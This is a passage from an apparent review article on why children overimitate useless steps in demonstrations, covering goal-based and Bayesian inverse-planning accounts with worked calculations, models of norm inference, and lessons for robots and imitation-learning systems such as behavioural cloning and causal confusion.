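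This remains a proposal, because Schachner and Carey tested only adults, and asked them to interpret actions rather than copy them. For support, they cite earlier findings that adults also overimitate, and that children copy a movement more closely when it has no external end. In a variation on the ear-touching task, for instance, children copied the exact movement more often when the adult reached to the side of his head and grasped the air instead of his ear. But both findings also fit the view that people copy useless steps as conventions, since adults follow conventions too and conventions often have no external result.

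Unlike other accounts, the proposal predicts that children should copy a step more the more obviously useless it is, because they then have a stronger reason to think that the adult performed it for its own sake. Yet children who are alone with a box tend to leave out claps and other gestures that do not touch it, and the children Lyons tested mostly ignored a useless step on a part that was not connected to the rest. Plausibly, the children who left out the claps understood that the adult wanted to clap but had no wish to clap themselves. If so, recognising a movement-based goal does not by itself explain copying. A child also needs a reason to adopt the goal, such as wanting to learn the activity or to be like the adult.

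The details of children's copying also limit what their goal could be. Most of the children who copied the useless turning of Lyons's basket turned it in an easier way than the adult had. If they had taken the adult's exact movement to be the goal, the easier way would have been a failure. At most, they took turning the basket to be a goal, however it was done.

### Whether a wider goal explains the copying

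Supporters of the goal-hierarchy account argue that overimitation is rational, and needs no special explanation, if the child's goal is to perform a whole type of action. They start by noting that one piece of behavior can be correctly described in several ways. A man who presses the switch on a kettle is also boiling water and making tea. Pressing the switch causes the water to boil, and he could have used a pan instead. The steps of a waltz, however, make up the waltz rather than cause it, so anyone who leaves them out is no longer waltzing.

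Similarly, if a child thinks that tapping a box is part of an activity, and not just a way to open the box, copying the tap is the efficient choice. Calling this overimitation is then misleading, since the child has copied no more than the activity requires. Supporters of this account accept that some copying is not rational in any sense, such as unconscious mimicry or the compulsive imitation seen in some neurological patients.

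*If you presume relevance you don't need a bifocal lens* disputes the need for a sharp division between practical and ritual-like actions. It offers an account like Southgate's, in which learners look for what is relevant in a communication, and argues that this can produce both faithful copying and free variation. On this view, an infant need not decide that hopping is a ritual before copying it. But children also copy useless steps from strangers who ignore them, which is hard to explain with an account based on communication.

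It is harder to tell whether the hierarchy of goals explains the copying or only redescribes it. To show that it explains the copying, researchers need evidence of a child's goal other than what the child copies. Schachner and Carey had such evidence for adults, from the adults' predictions of Tim's next move. For children, the best available evidence is how they react when a puppet leaves out the step.

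That evidence only partly supports the account. Calling the marble game "daxing" made children protest more, but it did not reliably change their own copying, which was already too common to rise much. The account is therefore better supported as an explanation of what children expect from others than of what they do themselves.

The account also doesn't explain how a child learns that a tap belongs to an activity. A person learning to waltz already knows that the dance exists, but a child with a new puzzle box has seen only one adult perform one sequence. The tap might be part of an activity or just that adult's habit.

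#### What counts as wasted for this person

People may be able to tell habits from goals by comparing a person's movements with how that person usually moves. In one of two experiments reported in *Beyond rationality* (Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, 2020), participants quickly learned an agent's quirks of movement and discounted them when working out its goal. In the other, participants described in their own words what an agent was doing. Whether they gave superfluous movement a purpose depended on how efficient the agent was by its own standard, not on how direct its path was.

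An observer should therefore measure waste against how the person usually acts. Suppose the woman at the biscuit jar usually takes about two seconds longer than necessary over everything, because she drums on tables, doors and cups. Two seconds of rapping on the lid is then normal for her, and the observer has no reason to look for a further goal. If she usually wastes no time, the same two seconds need an explanation.

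Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger did not study copying, but their finding suggests that children should copy a useless step less from a fidgety adult than from a brisk one. Most demonstrators at puzzle boxes are strangers, so children have little idea of how they usually move. In Beisert's study, however, infants who had got used to an adult doing things without her hands copied her head touch more than infants who had not seen her play this way. If infants discount movements that are typical of a person, they should have copied it less. The comparison is loose, since the blanket gave the adult a visible reason for not using her hands.

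#### When two people act together

A movement that is wasteful for one person may be useful when two people work together. Adults often exaggerate their movements when coordinating with a partner so that the partner can predict them, and some studies suggest that infants stop expecting each person to act efficiently when people share a goal. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, predicted that children would copy a useless step more after seeing two people perform it together than after seeing one person perform it alone. They reasoned that children might stop expecting each person to act efficiently, or might more readily see a joint action as a social convention.

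The need to coordinate could also have the opposite effect. If the step helps a partner, the observer has an explanation for it, just as a blanket explains why an adult uses her head to light a lamp. The observer then has less reason to think that anyone wanted the step for its own sake.

The 101 children in the experiment were 3 to 6 years old and attended kindergartens in Vienna and Budapest. They watched either one or two adults open a large wooden box to get a hidden object. Partway through, the adults touched the top of the box with a T-shaped stick, which had no effect. A single adult held the stick in one hand or both. When there were two adults, either one held it alone or each put a hand on it. Children who had seen one adult then took their turn alone, and those who had seen two took theirs with one of the adults.

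| How the adults held the stick | One adult demonstrated | Two adults demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| With one hand | 16 of 25 children copied (64%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| With two hands | 13 of 25 (52%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

None of the differences was significant. Overall, 58 per cent of children copied the step after watching one adult and 49 per cent after watching two. The margin of error on this difference is about 19 points, so seeing two adults might raise copying by up to about 10 points, but a large increase is unlikely.

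Rizvanović and colleagues point out that the joint demonstration may not have looked very joint. The two adults avoided looking at each other while they worked, and only one of them took out the object. When an adult worked with a child, she waited for the child to pick up the stick, which may have made her seem reluctant. Because the box was opaque, some children may have copied the step in case it mattered.

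About half the children left the stick alone. Nobody asked them what the adults had been trying to do, and they didn't watch a puppet whose actions they could object to. Some may have seen the touch as an unnecessary step in getting to the object, while others may have seen it as part of the adults' goal but not shared that goal.

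## Inferring necessary steps by Bayesian reasoning

A single demonstration fits several explanations of an odd step, but a child can still judge some of them more likely than others. Some were more plausible from the start, and some make what the adult did less of a coincidence. Bayes' rule specifies how to combine the two considerations. If h is a hypothesis and d is what someone has observed, then

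P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability the observer should give the hypothesis after the observation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

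An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Repeating an observation that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged.

### Working backwards from a choice

Planning starts from a goal and arrives at actions. In inverse planning, an observer starts from the actions and asks which goal would have made someone likely to choose them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model, borrowing the three terms of Gergely and Csibra's account:

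P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The principle of rational action supplies the likelihood, but in a softened form. An agent usually takes the cheapest action that achieves its goal and occasionally takes a dearer one. If two actions both achieve the goal and one costs Δ more, the agent picks the dearer one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(kΔ))

where k measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At k = 0 it picks at random, and when k is large it almost never wastes effort.

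Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 adults who watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the adults rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall anyway, the adults thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. Infants may similarly infer something about a lamp when an adult leaves their hands unused.

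The researchers also compared versions of the model with different assumptions about goals. One allowed only a single fixed goal, another let the goal change along the way, and another allowed a subgoal, so that a detour could be a visit to some place on the route. The version with changing goals matched the adults' ratings best in this experiment. Subgoals, like movement-based goals, can explain almost any detour, so the observer needs a prior that makes subgoals fairly rare.

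These adults had an easier task than an infant watching the lamp demonstration, because the experimenters marked the possible goals with letters. The infant must think of the possible goals as well as judge how likely each one is.

### The lamp in numbers

A small calculation shows how inverse planning would apply to the head touch. It starts from four invented assumptions:

- Before the demonstration, the infant gives a probability of 0.1 to "the head is required" and 0.9 to "any contact will do".
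- An adult who thinks the head is required always uses it.
- An adult who needs only contact, and whose hands are free, uses her head with probability 0.018.
- An adult who needs only contact, but whose hands are busy, always uses her head.

The figure of 0.018 comes from the formula for the probability of choosing the action that takes more effort. It assumes that k is 2, the value that best fitted the adults' ratings of the mazes, and that a head touch takes 2 units more effort than a hand press, so that 1 / (1 + exp(4)) = 0.018. Nobody has measured either quantity in infants.

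Suppose the infant sees one head touch by an adult with free hands. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "required" and 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.0162 for "any contact". The infant should therefore assign a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0162) = 0.86 to the head being required.

If the adult's hands were busy, the products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the belief stays at 0.10. The adult would have used her head either way, so this is no evidence about the lamp.

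However, "required" covers both causal necessity and convention. "Convention" here must also include the possibility that the adult simply wants to use her head, because in either case she bends down although a hand would work. Suppose the infant splits its prior of 0.1 equally between necessity and convention, sees an adult whose hands are free touch the lamp with her head, and then lights the lamp with its own hand.

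| Hypothesis | Before the demonstration | After the head touch | After the infant's hand lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal necessity | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Convention, or a wish to use the head | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Any contact will do | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Lighting the lamp by hand rules out the hypothesis that the head is necessary, because the lamp would then have stayed dark. The result is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so their relative odds stay the same and their probabilities now sum to 1. The more probable of the two has a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0162) = 0.76.

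After an infant lights the lamp by hand, the probability that the head matters in some way falls only from 0.86 to 0.76. An infant that wants to do things the adult's way still has nearly as much reason to bend down. This fits the infants who bent down after lighting the lamp by hand, and the finding that copying did not fall on a second turn. If the adult's hands were busy during the demonstration, the probability that using the head is a convention is about 0.05 after the same hand press, so an infant that wants to do things the adult's way has little reason to use its head at any point.

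The exact values depend heavily on the assumptions. The 0.86 would drop to 0.36 if adults did odd things for no particular reason one time in five instead of about one in 55, or if the infant's prior were 0.01 instead of 0.1. But under any such values, a head touch with free hands raises the infant's belief and a forced one leaves it unchanged, so the calculation supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

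Seeing an adult repeat an action several times in a row gives an infant little more evidence that the action is necessary than seeing it once. The adult in the original demonstrations touched the lamp with her head several times. If each touch were an independent choice, three would make the infant practically certain that using the head was necessary. But an adult who had a private reason for using her head the first time probably still has that reason a few seconds later.

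An infant can also draw the inference and have no wish to act on it, so a belief of 0.86 does not mean that 86 per cent of infants will copy. The calculation gives 0.86 even when the adult holds her free hands in the air, but infants seldom copied her in that case.

### Steps that vary between demonstrations

The lamp calculation relies on how much effort actions take, but a child can also discover a useless step by comparing demonstrations. If the woman at the biscuit jar raps the lid on some days and not on others, and the jar opens every time, the child can leave out the rap without any theory about her motives. Most overimitation studies prevent this comparison by showing children the same sequence every time.

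Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) modelled this kind of learning in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*. An adult performs three actions on a toy, such as a knock, a stretch and a roll, and the toy plays music. This is written ABC+, where the letters are the actions in order and the plus sign means that music followed. The cause might be the whole sequence or only the end of it, so the candidates are ABC, BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of sequences, each of which is enough to start the music. Its likelihood is 1 if it fits everything the child has seen and 0 if it doesn't.

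The prior builds each hypothesis by deciding, for every candidate sequence a, whether to include it. If q(a) is the probability of including it, then

P(h) ∝ (product of q(a) for each sequence in h) × (product of 1 − q(a) for each sequence not in h)

q(a) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−β(n − 2)))

where n is the number of actions in the sequence. The parameter p sets how many different causes the child expects, and a value below 0.5 means few. The parameter β sets how much the child favors longer sequences. Buchsbaum and colleagues justify it by the assumption that adults do not waste actions, so that whatever an adult did was probably needed. In this model, then, a child who expects efficiency copies more.

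Finally, the child has to choose what to do. The model assumes that the child picks a hypothesis as often as its probability warrants and then performs one of that hypothesis's sequences at random. If |h| is the number of sequences in h, the chance of performing sequence a is

P(a | d) = sum, over all hypotheses h that contain a, of (1 / |h|) × P(h | d)

#### An example with two demonstrations

Suppose the child sees ABC+ and then DBC+. Each of the four candidates, ABC, DBC, BC and C, may or may not be a cause, which makes 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses. The observations rule out three of them. One contains no cause at all, one contains only ABC and so cannot explain the music after DBC, and one contains only DBC and so cannot explain the music after ABC. The other 13 are consistent with both sequences.

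With p = 0.5 and β = 0, the prior is uniform and all 13 are equally likely. BC belongs to eight of them. It is the only cause in one, has one companion in three, two companions in three more, and three companions in the last. The chance that the child performs BC is therefore

(1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + 1/4) / 13 = 3.75 / 13 = 0.29

The calculation for C is identical. ABC can no longer be the only cause, so its chance is 2.75 / 13 = 0.21, and the same is true of DBC.

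The values that best fitted children's behavior were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. With these, q(a) is 0.31 for a sequence of three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one.

| Prior | ABC | DBC | BC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fitted | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

BC now leads because it is the longest sequence that both demonstrations share, but the child would still perform one of the two full sequences more than half the time. The most probable single hypothesis, at about 0.41, is that ABC and DBC both work and nothing shorter does.

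If DBC had produced no music, BC and C would both have been ruled out as causes because DBC contains them. ABC would then be the only cause left under either prior.

### The musical toy

Buchsbaum and colleagues then tried this with 81 children aged about three and a half to six. The experimenter said that the toy was new and that she didn't know how to make it play. She tried five sequences of three actions, each of them twice, and acted pleased or disappointed at the result. Each child saw one of three patterns of evidence:

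| Pattern | Music followed | No music followed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, on three of the five occasions | DEC, EDC |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | |

On the child's turn, the toy played as soon as the child performed C, regardless of what the child had done before, and the researchers counted only the actions up to that point. A second experiment repeated the BC pattern with an experimenter who said she knew the toy and would show the child how it worked. Each row of the next table covers 27 children.

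| What the children saw | Copied a full successful sequence | Performed only BC | Performed only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC pattern, adult guessing | 20 (74%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (15%) |
| BC pattern, adult guessing | 10 (37%) | 7 (26%) | 0 | 10 (37%) |
| C pattern, adult guessing | 8 (30%) | 0 | 8 (30%) | 11 (41%) |
| BC pattern, adult teaching | 14 (52%) | 0 | 0 | 13 (48%) |

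When the adult was guessing, children copied the full sequence half as often if the first action varied between successes. Seven children shortened the sequence to BC, which nobody had shown them on its own. Confusion doesn't explain this, because children who saw the C pattern watched the same actions and none of them performed BC. Eight of them performed only C, which was what the evidence supported.

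This result is a problem for automatic causal encoding. A supporter could reply that children at first treat every deliberate step as necessary, then revise that belief when they see a step vary. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it does show that preschoolers can use such variation as evidence that a step is unnecessary.

Children who saw the ABC pattern never saw the adult perform BC without doing A first, so nothing they saw could distinguish ABC from BC. Their readiness to perform all three actions must have come from what they already expected. With the fitted prior, the equations give ABC a 78 per cent chance and BC 22 per cent. The children favoured ABC even more strongly, with 20 performing the whole sequence and only one performing BC. For the BC pattern, the equations give BC a 49 per cent chance and split the rest among the full sequences.

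The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the children's choices, but the researchers had picked the two parameters to fit those choices. The model also leaves a good deal unexplained, because 25 of the 81 children did something other than copy a successful sequence or perform one of the expected endings. Some were evidently exploring, and a few invented actions, such as throwing the ball. Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that, because each child performed only one sequence that counted, nobody can tell whether individual children weighed several hypotheses or different children settled on different ones.

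The model also assumes that children copy only to get the music, although some may have included A for fun or because the experimenter had done it.

### A teacher's choice of demonstration

The children who saw a teacher watched the same actions and outcomes as those who saw the BC pattern from a guessing adult, yet none of them shortened the sequence to BC. The mix of full sequences and BC differed reliably between the two groups, but full copying rose only from 10 children with the guessing adult to 14 with the teacher, which could easily be chance. Almost half of the children who saw a teacher neither copied the full sequence nor shortened it to BC. The result is therefore better evidence that children avoid shortening a teacher's sequence than that they copy it in full more often. The researchers also took their comparison group from the first experiment instead of assigning children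 at random to a teacher or a guesser.

To explain the difference, Buchsbaum and colleagues added a term for how the adult chooses what to demonstrate. If a is the demonstrated sequence and e is its effect, then

P(h | a, e) ∝ P(e | h, a) × P(a | h) × P(h)

The new term is P(a | h), the chance that the adult would choose this demonstration if h were true. For someone who is guessing, it is the same under every hypothesis and makes no difference. A helpful teacher favors demonstrations that will lead the learner to the truth:

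P(a | h) for a teacher ∝ P(h | a, e) for the learner

Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, added an adult who knows what works and acts on purpose but isn't teaching anyone. The biscuit jar shows how these adults differ. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the lid needs a rap and that unscrewing is enough. Suppose also that if the woman knows how the jar works, she uses only methods that open it. She can use the long method, with the rap, or the short one, without it. She uses the long one, and the jar opens.

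| The woman | Chance of the long method if the rap is needed | Chance of the long method if unscrewing is enough | Child's belief that the rap is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Knows the jar and wants a biscuit | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Knows the jar and is teaching | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 |

The figure of one third assumes that the teacher chooses each method in proportion to the probability the learner would then give to the truth. If unscrewing is enough, the short method would make the learner certain of it, while the long method would leave the learner at a probability of one half. The teacher therefore chooses between the short and long methods in the ratio 1 to 1/2, and uses the long one a third of the time.

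A child who copies a teacher's useless step can therefore be reasoning well. The child assumes that a teacher wouldn't include a step for nothing, and in an overimitation experiment that assumption is false. But none of these women minds wasting effort. An observer who uses inverse planning would expect anyone who knows that unscrewing is enough to skip the rap almost every time, whether or not she is teaching. So expecting people to act efficiently can be enough to make a child overimitate, and teaching strengthens the inference.

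The extended model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with what the children did after watching the teacher, using the same parameters as in the first experiment. This is a fairer test than the original fit, though the model does not account for the 13 children who did something else.

Toddlers seem to respond differently. Tecwyn and colleagues showed 42 children aged 18 to 30 months a box that gave out stickers. An adult performed action A and then action B, but only B was needed to get a sticker. She either read a clipboard as she acted, acted deliberately without addressing the child, or made eye contact and used the child's name. When toddlers got a sticker, they had performed A first only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for children aged 3 to 5 in an earlier study with the same task. They performed A less often when it was on a separate box, but the adult's behaviour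 made no reliable difference.

Tecwyn and colleagues take this as evidence against natural pedagogy, which predicts that even infants learn differently from someone who addresses them. But their data are too weak to settle the question. Copying was so rare that there was little to compare, and a model in which learners recognise teaching fitted almost as well as one in which they don't. In the best-fitting model, toddlers had a prior of 0.93 that a single action is enough. They may have got some of this confidence from the study, since every child had a practice session in which a single action produced a sticker.

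### What each observation can separate

One can also use Bayes' rule to work out what a child would have to see to choose among the four readings of the rap on the biscuit jar.

| What the child sees | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She raps a lid that she could plainly just unscrew | Forced | Necessary, convention, wanted for itself |
| She raps stuck lids and just unscrews loose ones | Necessary, convention, wanted for itself | Forced |
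| Someone leaves out the rap and the jar stays shut | Convention, wanted for itself | Necessary, forced |
| Someone leaves out the rap and the jar opens | Necessary | Forced on the earlier occasion, convention, wanted for itself |
| Many people rap their lids, in varied circumstances | Forced, wanted for itself | Necessary, convention |
| She raps the lid and leaves the jar shut | Necessary, forced | Convention, wanted for itself |
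| Someone opens the jar without the rap and people object | Necessary, forced, wanted for itself | Convention |
| She opens an ordinary jar in exactly the same way again | Nothing new | Whatever was open before |

An observation counts against a reading if the reading makes the observation unlikely, but a child could usually explain the observation without giving up the reading. For example, the woman might rap a lid that looks loose because she thinks it is stuck, and people might object to a shortcut because they think it will damage the jar.

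The last row never helps to distinguish necessity from convention, because both lead an adult with free hands to use her head on the lamp. The two start out equally probable and stay that way after any number of identical head touches. Similarly, seeing ABC succeed a thousand times would not show whether BC is enough. A child who sees only the complete sequence, as most children in overimitation experiments do, has to rely on its prior. To learn more, the child must see someone leave out the step or try leaving it out.

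Convention and a personal wish are the hardest explanations to tell apart. The child can't reliably separate them by watching what the woman does with her own jar, because someone attached to a custom may follow it even when she is alone. The child needs to know what other people do and whether they mind when someone does otherwise.

### Inferring norms and goals together

The models so far have no separate term for a norm. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, add one, using the fact that a norm affects everyone in a place while a desire belongs to one person. Suppose a child knows that rapping on a lid isn't necessary and gives a probability of 0.1 to its being a custom that everybody follows. Suppose also that, without a custom, one person in five would rap for fun. Seeing one person rap raises the probability of a custom to 0.1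 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36. Seeing three people rap independently raises it to 0.93, because three people are unlikely to share an unusual taste by chance.

Tan and Ong asked 200 American adults about two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and a stranger called Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return it. The participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely once Bailey had left the tray, and more likely again if Casey asked. A model that included both norms and desires predicted their judgements better than models that left out either one. It is less clear how people think norms and desires are related. A version in which norms act on desires and also directly on behavior did best on average, with a correlation of 0.94, but two simpler versions reached 0.93 and 0.91.

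Learners who look for norms can infer some that don't exist. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates agents that gather apples beside a river that gets dirty. A newcomer assumes that the others share a set of rules while pursuing their own interests, so it treats an act against an agent's interests as evidence of a rule. The experienced agents followed five of 68 possible rules. After 300 steps, the newcomer had identified 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real.

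Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, while others came from accidents of what the newcomers saw. For example, the river never became very dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, and newcomers concluded that moving about beside a very dirty river was forbidden. To keep the calculation manageable, the newcomer also assessed each rule separately, so finding one rule that explained a behavior didn't make other explanations less likely. The learner expected rules and saw too few exceptions, which produced something rather like overimitation without any urge to copy or wish to be liked.

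Explanations should compete with one another, and adults' judgements suggest that they do. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, described everyday situations to 1,554 adults in six experiments. In one situation, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. They may be close, they may badly want the burrito, or there may be no knife within reach. The model adds a social cost to the usual physical one:

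cost = effort + discomfort, where discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is the intimacy of their relationship on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Participants took the shared bites as weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair badly wanted the burrito or if a knife was hard to get. Like the blanket in the lamp task, the distant knife is a physical obstacle that makes an odd action less informative about the people involved.

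The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average judgements in each part of the research. A version with no social cost could not infer a relationship, and a version with only the social cost did not capture the knife's influence. Chen and colleagues studied intimacy rather than customs, and adults rather than children. What an action reveals depends on what else the person could have done. The lamp calculation takes these alternatives as given, whereas the researchers needed a language model to list them. An infant who does not think of pressing the lamp by hand has no reason to find the head touch odd.

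People's reactions to a breach are the most direct evidence of a norm, but learners may not use all such evidence equally. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated communities with arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by. A newcomer could break a rule and still finish its task, but a red cross then marked it as an offender. The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after their own offences, less after other agents' offences, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. One model kept believing in a false rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty. Human participants said they relied either mainly on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. In a further test, the researchers gave all the other agents a harmless habit that nobody punished. The model they tested never mistook the habit for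 the rule, though it performed worse under two of the eight rules.

All these models treat norms and desires as separate causes that an observer can infer from behavior. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) disagrees, arguing that people construct their preferences as they go, from their memories, the company they are in and their sense of who they are. Preferences therefore result from social life and are not an independent source of action. The paper also argues that methods that infer fixed preferences from behavior fail when someone who liked rock music comes to like electronic music.

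Changing tastes pose little difficulty, since one of the maze models already allowed goals to change. The more basic objection has some support from Tan and Ong's own participants, who thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm of doing so. Similarly, a woman may rap a lid because she likes to, and like to because her family always did. Convention and personal wish then both explain her rapping, so a child would be wrong to make them share a fixed amount of probability. Whether the lid needs the rap still has a definite answer, which the child can find by trying to unscrew the lid without rapping it.

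## What machines that learn from demonstrations can take from the children

Like a child, a robot that watches someone tap a puzzle box and then open it cannot tell from the demonstration alone what the tap is for. The two main methods for teaching machines from demonstrations handle a useless step differently.

In behavioural cloning, the machine learns to predict the demonstrator's next action in each situation and then performs the action it predicts, without needing any information about what the actions are for. This is close to imitation. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a reward, a numerical score for outcomes or actions, that would explain the demonstrator's actions. It then plans its own actions to get as much of that reward as it can. This can produce emulation, but only if the inferred reward covers the result and not the manner of reaching it.

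### A tap that costs 1

In an invented example, tapping a box takes 1 unit of effort and does nothing. Of the people who demonstrate how to open the box, 95 per cent tap it first, and all of them get the toy inside.

A cloner shown the closed box predicts a tap with a probability of 0.95, so it taps about 95 per cent of the time. If a heavier stick raises the effort of a tap to 3, the cloner taps just as often, because it has learned nothing about effort.

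Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version of the second method, assumes that demonstrators usually choose the better course of action and sometimes a worse one:

P(sequence of actions) ∝ exp(reward of the sequence)

The designer decides which features of a sequence can carry reward. Suppose that one of them is "tapped", with an unknown weight w, and that the learner already knows what effort costs. The toy adds the same reward with or without a tap, so it cancels out and leaves

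P(tap) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost − w))

When tapping takes 1 unit of effort, the formula gives 0.95 if w = 1 + ln 19 = 3.94. In effect, the learner models people as liking tapping nearly four times as much as they dislike a unit of effort. When tapping takes 3 units, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 3.94)) = 0.72, so the learner taps less often but still most of the time.

Leaving out the "tapped" feature does not solve the problem. A learner that can attach reward only to the toy cannot explain why anyone taps. If it also estimates how much people care about effort, the best fit is that they don't care at all, so it taps half the time, however much effort tapping takes.

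Two further learners make assumptions about what the tap is for. One treats the tap as necessary and values the toy at 10. The other treats it as a local convention, worth 3.94 wherever the custom holds and nothing elsewhere. If both choose by the same slightly random rule, the four learners tap this often:

| Learner | Tap costs 1 | Tap costs 3 | Costs 3, after the box has opened without a tap | Costs 3, in a place without the custom |
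|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloner | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reward learner with a "tapped" feature | 95% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Treats the tap as necessary | Over 99% | Over 99% | 5% | Over 99% |
| Treats the tap as a convention | 95% | 72% | 72% | 5% |

The reward learner and the convention learner behave identically until they move to a new setting. The reward learner keeps following the local custom there because it has recorded the custom as good in itself. Preschoolers are more like the convention learner, since they copied useless steps less when the context of the action changed.

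The few demonstrators who do not tap are the most informative, because they get the toy anyway. A learner can believe the tap is necessary only if it never sees these demonstrators or ignores their results. The cloner learns from them only to skip the tap 5 per cent of the time.

### The driver who waits for the brake light

The tap example is about what an action brings about, but a cloner can also be wrong about what made the demonstrator act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. In one version, its input includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car does not brake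 for pedestrians. A network without the dashboard in its input drives better, even though it has less information.

The mistake doesn't show during training because the person in the recordings always brakes for the right reasons. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it sees, and the link between the light and the need to brake disappears. Researchers now usually call this failure causal confusion.

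de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving simulation in which one network also received the car's recent path. It predicted the human driver's actions better than a network without this history (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4 on average. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

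Their remedy is to test different hypotheses about which input variables influence the demonstrator. Each of n variables may or may not do so, which gives 2ⁿ hypotheses. They train a single network that can act on any of these, then narrow them down in one of two ways. The machine can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the hypotheses lead to different actions, or it can act on some of the hypotheses and see which earn the most reward.

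Later research has made the problem more manageable but has not solved it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of it, in which the machine repeats the demonstrator's previous action, with a method that needs no practice in the environment. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often makes robots worse, and that most of the best ones act only on what they currently see. Its own method has the robot use only a few meaningful moments from its past. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reports that even robot models with extensive earlier training remain sensitive to irrelevant things in view.

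Inferring a reward does not prevent this kind of confusion either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which machines learned rewards from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The machines relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

Some remedies use cues that children also use. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to guide what a cloner attends to. Adding it to an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training improved that method. A machine can learn from gaze data that the demonstrator was watching the pedestrian and not the dashboard. Gaze helps less with a useless tap on a box, because people look at the box while tapping it.

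### Explaining a demonstration by planning

The head-touch inference depends on what else the adult could have done. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built a robot system that explicitly compares what a demonstrator did with what they could have done instead. It explains each demonstration with a short computer program. Given any scene, the program lists the goals, the order of the subgoals and the constraints to respect, for example to put the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. The robot must infer this program from one to three demonstrations.

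The system first turns camera images into a model of the objects and their positions. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then proposes candidate programs. A planner scores each candidate by calculating how a fairly efficient agent would have carried it out in the demonstrator's situation. The vision-language model uses the scores to propose better candidates, and the cycle repeats. The scoring follows Bayes' rule, with the programs as hypotheses and the demonstrations as observations.

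The planner estimates how likely a demonstration is by comparing the demonstrator's strategy with others that would have achieved the same goals. A detour counts as evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that subgoal. Gergely attributed the same reasoning to infants, but the planner computes the alternatives instead of assuming them.

The planner also allows for the fact that people prefer strategies that are hard to get wrong. It samples many ways of carrying out each strategy and calculates

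F = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost), counting failed attempts as 0)

where β measures how strongly the agent avoids costly movements. Suppose that β is 1 and that the planner samples four attempts at each of two strategies. All four attempts at one strategy succeed at a cost of 2, so F is 2. With the other strategy, one attempt succeeds at a cost of only 1 and three fail, so F is about 2.4. The planner therefore expects a sensible person to choose the reliable strategy, although the other has the cheapest single attempt.

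Another part of the score rewards explanations that account for details. If a person carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way, "put the mug on the coaster" fits the action. But few of the low-effort ways to move a mug would happen to keep it upright, so the planner gives a higher score to the explanation that includes keeping it upright.

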